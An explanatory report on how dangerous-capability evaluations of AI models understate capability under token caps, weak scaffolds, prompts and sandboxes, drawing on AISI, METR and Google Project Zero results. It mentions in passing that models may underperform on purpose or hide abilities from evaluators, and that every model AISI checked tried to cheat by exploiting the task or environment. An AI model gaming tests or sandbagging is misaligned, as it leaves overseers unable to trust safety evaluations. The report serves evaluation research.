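# Estimating a Model's Dangerous Capabilities from Restricted Tests, with Evidence from Missile and Warhead Estimates

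## What a restricted test says about capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them. Testers usually restrict the model by capping the amount of text it may produce, choosing its tools, and cutting it off from outside systems. They have to judge from the score what the model could do for people who face different limits, or almost none.

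A small result from AISI's cybersecurity tests shows the difficulty. AISI estimates that six of the tasks would each take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. It failed at least one attempt at the sixth task, but solved it every time when AISI removed the cap.

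The failed attempts showed that GPT-5.5, with AISI's software around it and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, does not reliably finish that task. They did not show that the model lacked the skill, and AISI found that it had the skill by raising the token limit. Other limits are harder to lift, because nobody can let a model attack a real bank as a test, or test it with software that other people have yet to write. In such cases the evaluator has to infer from the restricted result what the model could do without the restriction.

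### The terms

Capability means what a model can do when it is trying and well equipped, and propensity means what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws a very similar distinction. A model that turns down a request for attack code because its developer trained it to has a propensity to refuse, but it may still be able to write the code.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word is awkward for software, but they do not assume that models are agents. On this account, a capability depends on what would happen under suitable conditions, which a given test may not provide. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same distinction using the older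 terms "competence", for having a capability, and "performance", for successfully showing it, which is what every test score measures.

Definitions of capability vary, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Under a strict reading, GPT-5.5 has one capability with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and another without it. The choice of definition does little harm as long as capability claims state the conditions, but often they do not. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the conditions as a claim about a testing configuration.

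Elicitation is work done after training to bring out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include using prompts to break a task into parts, giving the model tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage long tasks.

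A token budget is the amount of text a model may process and produce before a test stops it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens, so a model uses up its budget by rereading its earlier work as well as by answering. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a tested model away from outside systems. A proxy task is a safe or simpler task evaluators use in place of the dangerous one.

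Scores matter most near a capability threshold, a level at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that itself tests models, found such thresholds in nine of AI companies' twelve published safety policies. Under OpenAI's policy, which has two thresholds, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before the company deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

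In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The threshold therefore concerns what a model can do when it has those tools and that access, so a test that withholds the tools measures less than the threshold covers.

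### From a test to a judgement

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an AI safety research group, divides a capability evaluation into four steps.

1. Choose a risk measure. The developer specifies the outcome it is worried about, as a yes-or-no question or as a score.
2. Build a proxy task. It resembles the tasks that lead to the dangerous outcome, or includes easier components of them.
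3. Elicit. The developer applies a procedure, such as prompting, scaffolding or further training, that is supposed to bring out the highest performance the model could reach on the proxy.
4. Extrapolate. From the proxy result the developer estimates a bound on the original risk measure.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, fits this scheme well, though AISI does not refer to the scheme by name. The worry was that a model could attack company networks on its own. As a proxy, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI gave the model network access, explicit instructions and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

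AISI concluded from the test that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

The extrapolation assumes that the proxy is similar to the real task, and no score on the proxy can confirm this. Harding and Sharadin call the similarity between test and deployment "ecological validity", and they illustrate the wider problem with vases. Someone who can spot forged Yuan dynasty vases has shown an ability to spot forged Ming vases only if the two sorts are sufficiently alike. Likewise, a model's score on a simulated network shows what it can do on a real one only if the two networks are sufficiently alike.

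Elicitation also depends on an unstated comparison between the developer's testers and the outsiders who will later try to get dangerous work out of the model. Redwood Research points out that the testers' best result is an upper limit on what those outsiders could achieve only if the testers are at least as capable. It thinks a hundred full-time contractors would probably outdo the likely pool of lone terrorists, but does not think they would outdo everyone who works with openly released models.

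### Why a success counts for more than a failure

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task. Showing that it cannot is harder, because that claim covers every set-up that the stated conditions allow, and nobody has tried most of them. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, worked with a poorly designed scaffold, refused because it was trained to be cautious, or underperformed on purpose. The evaluator has to rule out these other causes before treating the failure as a limit on capability.

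A success on a test gives a lower bound on a model's capability, but a failure gives an upper bound only with further premises about how good the elicitation was and whether the model cooperated. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), an early statement of this point, argues that no principled method exists for telling whether an evaluator has brought out the best a model can do. Its main example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. When another team put a new scaffold around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

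The view that restricted tests give only lower bounds on capability is now close to standard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the view a commonplace and tries to derive it from the evaluator's limits instead of the model's. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator does can hide this by answering as if it drew only the coarser ones, but it cannot fake a distinction it misses, because it must give the same reply to inputs that look the same to it. A purely behavioural test therefore cannot establish a ceiling unless the model cooperates. The proof covers only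 the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient.

Redwood Research's post defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, which conflicts with this less than it seems to. The bound applies to one deployment whose conditions stay fixed, and it depends on separate arguments about the testers' skill and the model's honesty. Barnett and Thiergart allow something similar for misuse by people, because evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could find, not the model's full potential. They doubt that present evaluations manage even that. They don't extend this allowance to a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester discovered.

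Lower bounds need some care too. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. It should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attackers do not draw their tasks from it. A pass also counts as a lower bound only after someone has checked how the model passed, because a model can appear to complete a difficult task when it has actually exploited the task or its environment. AISI has begun to monitor its tests for this kind of cheating, and every model it checked attempted it.

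A failure also gives some evidence about capability, but how much depends on what stopped the model. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading this as weakness in that field, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise. Its performance on the simulated attacks was also still improving at the 100-million-token cap. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. The earlier failure was thus a poor guide to what a model of the same name would soon do, although the later result does not show that the earlier version could have succeeded with more tokens.

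AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that every model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a marking scheme that physicians helped design, levelled off within the usual token budget. A shortage of tokens therefore probably does not explain the missing points, though a poor prompt or an unhelpful scaffold still could.

### Why evaluators restrict tests

The most obvious reason to restrict a test is cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in cyber tests at 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. These costs add up because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several repeats of each. Evaluators keep the total down by capping steps, tokens, time or money. These caps assume that a larger budget would barely change the score. That was mostly true for older models, which lost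 track of long tasks, recovered badly from mistakes and soon stopped improving. AISI found the assumption breaking down in cyber tests for models released from November 2025 onwards, which made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

Evaluators also want to compare models over time, and AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap so that it can compare this year's models with last year's. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. The resulting figure is therefore useful for tracking a trend but is a poor estimate of the models' maximum capability. McFadyen and colleagues note more generally that a shared set-up makes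 comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that each model performs at its best.

Some limits on testing exist for safety, and more funding would not remove them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen will not have anyone make one, so the test must use a proxy task. Sandboxes are also a safety measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names sandboxed environments as the means of containing models during research. However, a sandboxed model may lack the live internet, real targets and outside help that it would have in use.

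Many outside evaluators face a further problem because they can reach a commercial model only through the developer's interface. Harding and Sharadin note that such an interface may filter inputs and outputs and insert instructions before the user's first message, often without the user seeing it. Unlike a token cap that testers set themselves, a hidden filter can go unnoticed, so testers may mistake its effect for a weakness of the model.

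### The comparison with weapons tests

Analysts of other countries' missiles and warheads also have to infer performance in real use from a few tests, run under conditions that may differ from it. A state may fire a missile almost straight up, and analysts then work out how far it would fly on an ordinary path. Seismologists estimate the power of an underground nuclear explosion from the shaking it causes at distant stations. Analysts have also judged a missile's accuracy from test flights over routes it would never take in a war. Each estimate combines what was observed with an assumption, for instance about the weight the missile carried or the rock beneath the test site. The comparison is imperfect, since a missile cannot recognise a test and hold back, as a model might. It is still useful because later evidence has exposed errors or hidden assumptions in all three kinds of estimate.

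## Limits on compute and number of attempts

An analyst of foreign missiles can study only the flights that another state chooses to conduct, but an evaluator who has capped a model's tokens can raise the cap and run the test again. Anyone with the money can therefore measure how the cap affects a score. AISI did so several times in 2026. The higher cap changed estimates of what current models can do on some kinds of task and made almost no difference on others.

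### How a cap ends a run

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. At each step it runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, which adds to the token count. When the count reaches the cap, the testing software stops the run, and the evaluator scores whatever the model has submitted by then. On a pass-or-fail task, an unfinished run counts as a failure, even if the model was one command away from the answer.

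Long runs are also limited by how much text a model can take in at once. Among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested for their June 2026 paper, the lowest limit was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, they had the model summarise its earlier steps and continue from the summary. An evaluator who raises the token budget without a similar method may see little gain, because the model loses track of its own work.

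Evaluators usually cap SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, at between 50 and 250 turns and set a time limit for TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line. Outside testers may have little control over their limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share one rate-limited connection to a model and sometimes have days instead of weeks to use it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing resources of the test environment could also shift scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models.

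A run can fail before it reaches the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues also stopped a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models received no feedback on their answers, about a third of the TerminalBench runs ran out of tokens, compared with at most 8% on each of the four other benchmarks. Most runs on those four ended because the model had started to repeat itself, and extra tokens alone would probably not have made them succeed.

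### The score as a curve

In a catalogue of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) starts from the score as a function of what the evaluator spends, whether in tokens, money or time. To draw such a curve, McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt under a high cap and noted the token count κ at which it first reached its best score s. The average score at any smaller budget t is then

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

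where N is the number of attempts, and the last term equals one if attempt i had reached its best score by t tokens and zero if it had not. An attempt that succeeded after 12 million tokens therefore counts as a success at a budget of 20 million and as a failure at 10 million.

A score from a capped test is one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. The score at 2 million tokens in a run with a budget of 50 million may differ from the score in a test capped at 2 million, because an agent that knows its budget may plan differently. METR recommends telling agents their budget but does not know how large this effect is in practice.

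AISI published its first curves of this kind in March 2026, together with the AI security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its own cyber tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on a separate set. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. AISI had enough runs to show that the curves rise, but too few to estimate the success rate precisely at any one budget.

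AISI's July study suggests a reason for the steady rise. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents complete more of the longer tasks. AISI warns that individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

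Redwood Research's February 2026 post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may use more compute. It may spend more relative to what a human would cost on the same task, or it may be doing larger tasks. If AISI's pattern holds, a token cap works much like a limit on working hours, and it rules out long tasks however skilled the model is.

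### The same models under two caps

AISI measures its cyber time horizon at an 80% success rate. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours for the leading models of mid-2026. Raising only the cap, to 50 million tokens, increases the estimate for the same models to roughly 14 hours.

Suppose a government is worried about attacks that would take an expert a full working day. The 2-hour figure suggests that such attacks are still some way beyond the models, while the 14-hour figure suggests that the models can already carry them out most of the time, at least where the work resembles AISI's test tasks. The relevant figure depends on how much an attacker can spend. At the prices AISI paid in March, an average run under the 50-million cap cost about as much as an inexpensive lunch.

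The cap also makes the models seem to improve more slowly. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released in the year before the July study, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A low cap cuts off long tasks first because they need the most tokens, and newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the cap understates the newest models' abilities most. Anyone who plans from the capped trend will expect a given horizon later than a user with a larger budget will reach it.

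The 14-hour figure is less certain than the increase it illustrates. In May, AISI said the longest task in its suite was 12 hours long, so the estimate appears to extend beyond the tasks that support it. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the suite, relying on expert guesses for the rest. The July estimates come from a penalised fit, a statistical method that can produce a finite number even when a model passes nearly every task, but in that case the number depends heavily on the method. It would be safer to say that the larger budget raised the horizon from a couple of hours to near the limit of what the suite can measure.

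Simulated network attacks avoid part of this problem because they are longer. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne, Inman and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate attack, and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% with no plateau, and required no technical skill from the operator. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network also rose, from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the industrial system, the most recent models still averaged fewer than two steps.

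The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps. Later models finished the attack, but AISI reports that none did so with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that none of the models could finish the attack. The human times used for comparison are also rough estimates. Folkerts and colleagues estimate that the whole attack would take an expert 14 hours, while AISI's July post gives about 20.

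AI researcher Noam Brown argues in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that evaluators should plot performance against compute and that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic use at high budgets.

### Tasks on which more tokens changed little

Large budgets may help unusually much on cyber tasks, because an agent can try an attack and see at once whether it worked. McFadyen and colleagues therefore ran six models, dating from May 2025 to March 2026, on five benchmarks from other fields. They compared results at the budget that published tests typically allow with results at a much larger one.

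| Benchmark | Content | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
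| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Models varied widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems. The small gains on software also need careful interpretation, because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range, where most of the benefit had already been gained. When AISI went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the same two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap.

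HealthBench shows a much clearer plateau, with almost no improvement from a compute budget hundreds of times larger. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, which further work in a closed test would not supply. McFadyen and colleagues also think the automated marking or their scaffold could be responsible. AISI's broader explanation is that extra compute helps when an agent can check its own work but does little when feedback is weak or absent. A written test of biological knowledge might behave more like HealthBench than like a hacking task, though neither study tried such a test.

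While comparing scaffolds on software tasks in February 2026, METR noticed that the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 had not clearly levelled off at a cap of 8 million tokens. It repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed, so METR concluded that the token budget was probably not a major factor.

This finding complicates the rule that a rising curve means hidden capability. METR told its agents how many tokens they had left, and had suspected that an agent running low might rush to submit its answers just before the end. If agents time their submissions this way, the curve can rise near the cap even when a larger cap would add little. However, the finding covers only one model, whose starting budget was already more than three times AISI's standard cap. It does not contradict the jump AISI found between 2.5 and 50 million tokens on other tasks with newer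 models.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in August 2026, found diminishing returns from inference compute, and eventually a plateau, for models from every release period it examined. But the largest budget that was still useful grew over time, so a cap that was generous for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

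Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests that some models benefit from extra compute only up to the most they used on any one task during training, while others keep improving beyond that amount and reach levels of performance that never occurred in training. He regards this second ability as fairly recent, expects it to grow, and thinks it makes dangerous capability evaluations much harder. If he is right, a plateau in an older model is weak evidence that a newer one will stop improving at the same point.

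### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten. A single long attempt gives the model room to explore, notice a mistake and go back, while splitting the tokens lets it start afresh each time. The task usually counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts at the full budget for each benchmark. Ten short attempts raised the solve rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where they counted an above-median score as a success, the rate rose from 50% to 78%. The plateau on HealthBench is therefore specific to the single long attempt, and a model that stops improving as it continues may still do better by starting again. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was only about 3 percentage points. Newer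 models gained less from fresh starts, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the fairly narrow range in the number of tokens a model needs to succeed at a given task. If a task takes about 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 3 million each will almost certainly all fail, and a hundred will not help much.

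At very large budgets, several independent attempts may again work better than one long session. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used for chess players. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best always adds 400 Elo points, because the best of ten attempts beats an eleventh ten times in eleven. The agents kept improving throughout their long sessions, but past a certain length they gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and the additional tokens would have helped more in a new session.

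Counting a model as successful if any of its many attempts succeeds assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. That is easy when an attack either gets into the system or fails, and extra attempts can then make a large difference. METR cites a result for AlphaCode, an earlier program-writing system, whose success rate rose from near zero on the first try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. Someone following instructions for a laboratory procedure has no such easy check, so one right answer among nine wrong ones may be of little use.

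Evaluators also repeat tasks to measure how often a model succeeds. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool from August 2026 that ends the repeats once the estimated success rate is precise or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success on a dangerous task may be what the evaluator is looking for. The tool reduces only the number of attempts, so each attempt still needs a large enough budget.

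### Cost per success

Larger token budgets eventually waste money. Irregular has proposed finding the point where this happens by measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their harder tasks, and AISI suggests using it as a guide when choosing a budget. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost from under $1 on the easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

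An attacker trying to keep costs low would set the cap at the bottom of the dip. That cap is a poor guide to the most a model can do, because an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target may be willing to pay for the less efficient part of the curve. Prices also fall, as AISI points out, so a criminal group may later be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford at the time of the test.

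METR has tried comparing agents with people on cost, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent at the same job. METR illustrated this with a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The method needs performance curves for both the agent and people, and few dangerous tasks have a curve for people.

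### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Evaluators would like to infer the results of long runs from short ones, which use less compute. AISI listed this as an open question in July 2026 and said it was developing methods. The obvious approach is to measure the first part of the curve and extend it, since success on AISI's cyber tasks rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

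Extending a straight line from early results can overestimate or underestimate what a model would do with a larger budget. The agents in *When Agents Slow Down* gained less from each tenfold increase as their budgets grew, so a line through their early results would overestimate the later ones. On "The Last Ones", a line based on completed attacks would have stayed at zero until 30 million tokens, underestimating what was possible with more tokens.

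Jorgensen and colleagues report the most specific result so far. For each task, they use Bayesian methods to fit a separate S-shaped curve for the chance that the model has succeeded by a given number of tokens. Twenty runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation uses far more tokens, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and 50 million tokens per run.

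However, it is easier to tell two generations of models apart than to predict how far the newer one will get. Each new model solved some tasks that its predecessors could not, and Jorgensen and colleagues found those tasks hard to predict from limited data and older models. A developer needs to know about those tasks to judge whether a model is about to cross a capability threshold.

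## Limits on prompts, tools and scaffolding

An evaluator can raise a token cap by changing one number, but improving a prompt or a scaffold takes skilled work, and nobody knows in advance whether another week of it would double the score or leave it unchanged. Published results include both large gains and no gain. In 2024, Google researchers raised one model's score on a set of hacking tests from 5% to 100%, mainly by giving it better software to work with. In 2026, METR found that two commercial coding scaffolds did no better than its own general-purpose ones.

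### What a scaffold adds

A language model only takes in text and produces more of it. The scaffold, also called a harness, controls what the model sees at each step, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, retries after errors, shortens the record when it grows too long and determines when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that all these design choices affect a benchmark score, although scores are usually published with only the model's name.

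The simplest widely used scaffold is ReAct, in which the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. METR also uses a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding products, come with much longer prompts that include instructions to keep a to-do list.

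The choice of tools can raise or lower a score. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions about laboratory biology in 2025, the model had no search or bioinformatics tools, which a person seeking its help could easily supply. In some of the cyber tests, Anthropic gave the same model a scaffold called Incalmo that handled the low-level steps of a network attack. The model extracted all the target data at least once in two of three large simulated networks with Incalmo, but solved none of four other network challenges without it, in 30 attempts at each. The tasks differed, so these results don't measure Incalmo's effect, and Anthropic noted that Incalmo did not yet work outside those simulated networks. But a scaffold built for one job can supply some of the skill itself, and the score then reflects the model and scaffold together.

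A faulty scaffold can also cause failures unrelated to the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that two scaffolds gave agents a copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, that differed from the grading software's copy. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with its copy, and the grading software then crashed.

### METR's three kinds of failure

In 2024 METR published guidelines for deciding which failures an evaluator should count against a model. The aim was to estimate what the model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation, without having to do all of that elicitation. The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and provides a command line, room to reason and some way of managing long tasks. The evaluator then improves the set-up on a development set of tasks and keeps a separate test set for the final score. At both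 stages, the evaluator reads the failed runs and sorts them into three kinds.

*Spurious failures* have little to do with underlying capability, and a small fix that works on nearly all tasks would remove them. For example, a bug may cut off part of the instructions before they reach the model, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. METR recommends correcting every such failure, even on the test set. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. When the model's behaviour causes the failure, an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and the mistake should recur in the same direction.

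*Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator should try to remove them on the development set, through further training or a better scaffold, but should still count any that appear on the test set in the score.

*Trade-offs* are failures that are easy to correct on one task, but the correction may hurt performance on another. METR's example is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on others. The evaluator may correct trade-offs as if they were spurious failures, or fix the most important ones on the development set and treat those that remain on the test set as real failures.

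METR's term "real failures" is slightly misleading because it includes failures caused by insufficiently sophisticated scaffolding. Even a score free of spurious failures is therefore not an upper bound on the model's capability. The rule for spurious failures can also overstate capability, because it counts a refused task as a success when the model might have failed it anyway.

METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this scheme, or shown by experiment that the three kinds were natural groups or responded to elicitation as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

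Later evidence only partly tests the scheme. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview later in 2024, it found that the model did not outperform the best public model it had already tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. A few days of work on the scaffold had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. One METR researcher informally estimated that, in experiments with earlier models, a little effort could fix about half the failures METR classed as spurious. If so, METR applied the category more broadly than it defined it, and counting every such run as a success would overstate what modest elicitation can achieve.

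AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 records of test runs and reports refusals and errors in using tools. The review confirms that failures of the kind METR calls spurious occur in a government's own safety tests, but it doesn't show whether correcting them improves forecasts of what a model will later do.

### Second teams that got more from the same model

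In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to improve much on their result, and suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try. In June 2024, Google researchers did something very similar with a Meta test, and Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example comes from their result.

Meta's benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, gave a model the full source code of a small program. The model had to find an input that would crash the program or, in some of the tests, make it output a score that normal use could not produce. It had to give its answer in a fixed format, without any reasoning. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard, because a human researcher would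 form a guess, try it and revise it.

They built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model reason at length, browse the code, run short programs, watch the target in a debugger and have its answer checked automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They also reran Meta's original prompt, which lets readers separate the benefit of the scaffold from that of extra attempts. The table gives their scores on the "buffer overflow" tests, where 1.00 is perfect.

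| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper (the "5%" in later accounts). With the Naptime scaffold, the model reached 1.00 within ten attempts, but it reached only 0.20 in twenty attempts without the scaffold. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models could not reliably chain together the tool calls Naptime required.

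The prompt also affected the score. Meta did not tell the model that it had to exploit a flaw, and at first neither did Glazunov and Brand. When they added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

The jump from 5% to 100% is also the study's most dramatic result. For a second group of memory tests, Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution and added a tool that detects crashes more reliably. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.26 without Naptime and 0.32 with it on a single attempt. Over 20 attempts, it scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it. Glazunov and Brand still thought models had to improve substantially before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta may therefore have been right about the danger in 2024, but its test was far too weak to show that.

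The other well-known case concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks in machine learning. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, compares two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), informally called Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic got 0.21 from the model on part of RE-Bench, while METR had earlier got 0.51 on the same part. A score of 0 matches the reference solution the model is given at the start, and 1 matches a human expert. Anthropic's newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24, so the difference between the two testers was about ten times the difference between the two models.

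This case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic confirms the newer model's score of 0.2386 and describes the improvement over the older model as very mild and within the noise. It also says that it ran a modified version of four tasks and that differences in its infrastructure made the scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman admits in a footnote to assuming that worse elicitation caused the gap, and describes the post's examples of bad elicitation as cherry-picked. The gap could come from prompts and scaffolds, from the changes to the tasks, or from the computers the tasks ran on.

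The models in both cases are now outdated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists a success rate of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 across the seven RE-Bench tasks. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail, so this figure is not on the same scale as 0.21 and 0.51.

### METR's comparison of February 2026

METR often hears that its time horizons must be too low because companies have put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 it published a direct check. It remeasured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 under Claude Code instead of ReAct, and of GPT-5 under Codex instead of Triframe, with the same token budget for each model as before.

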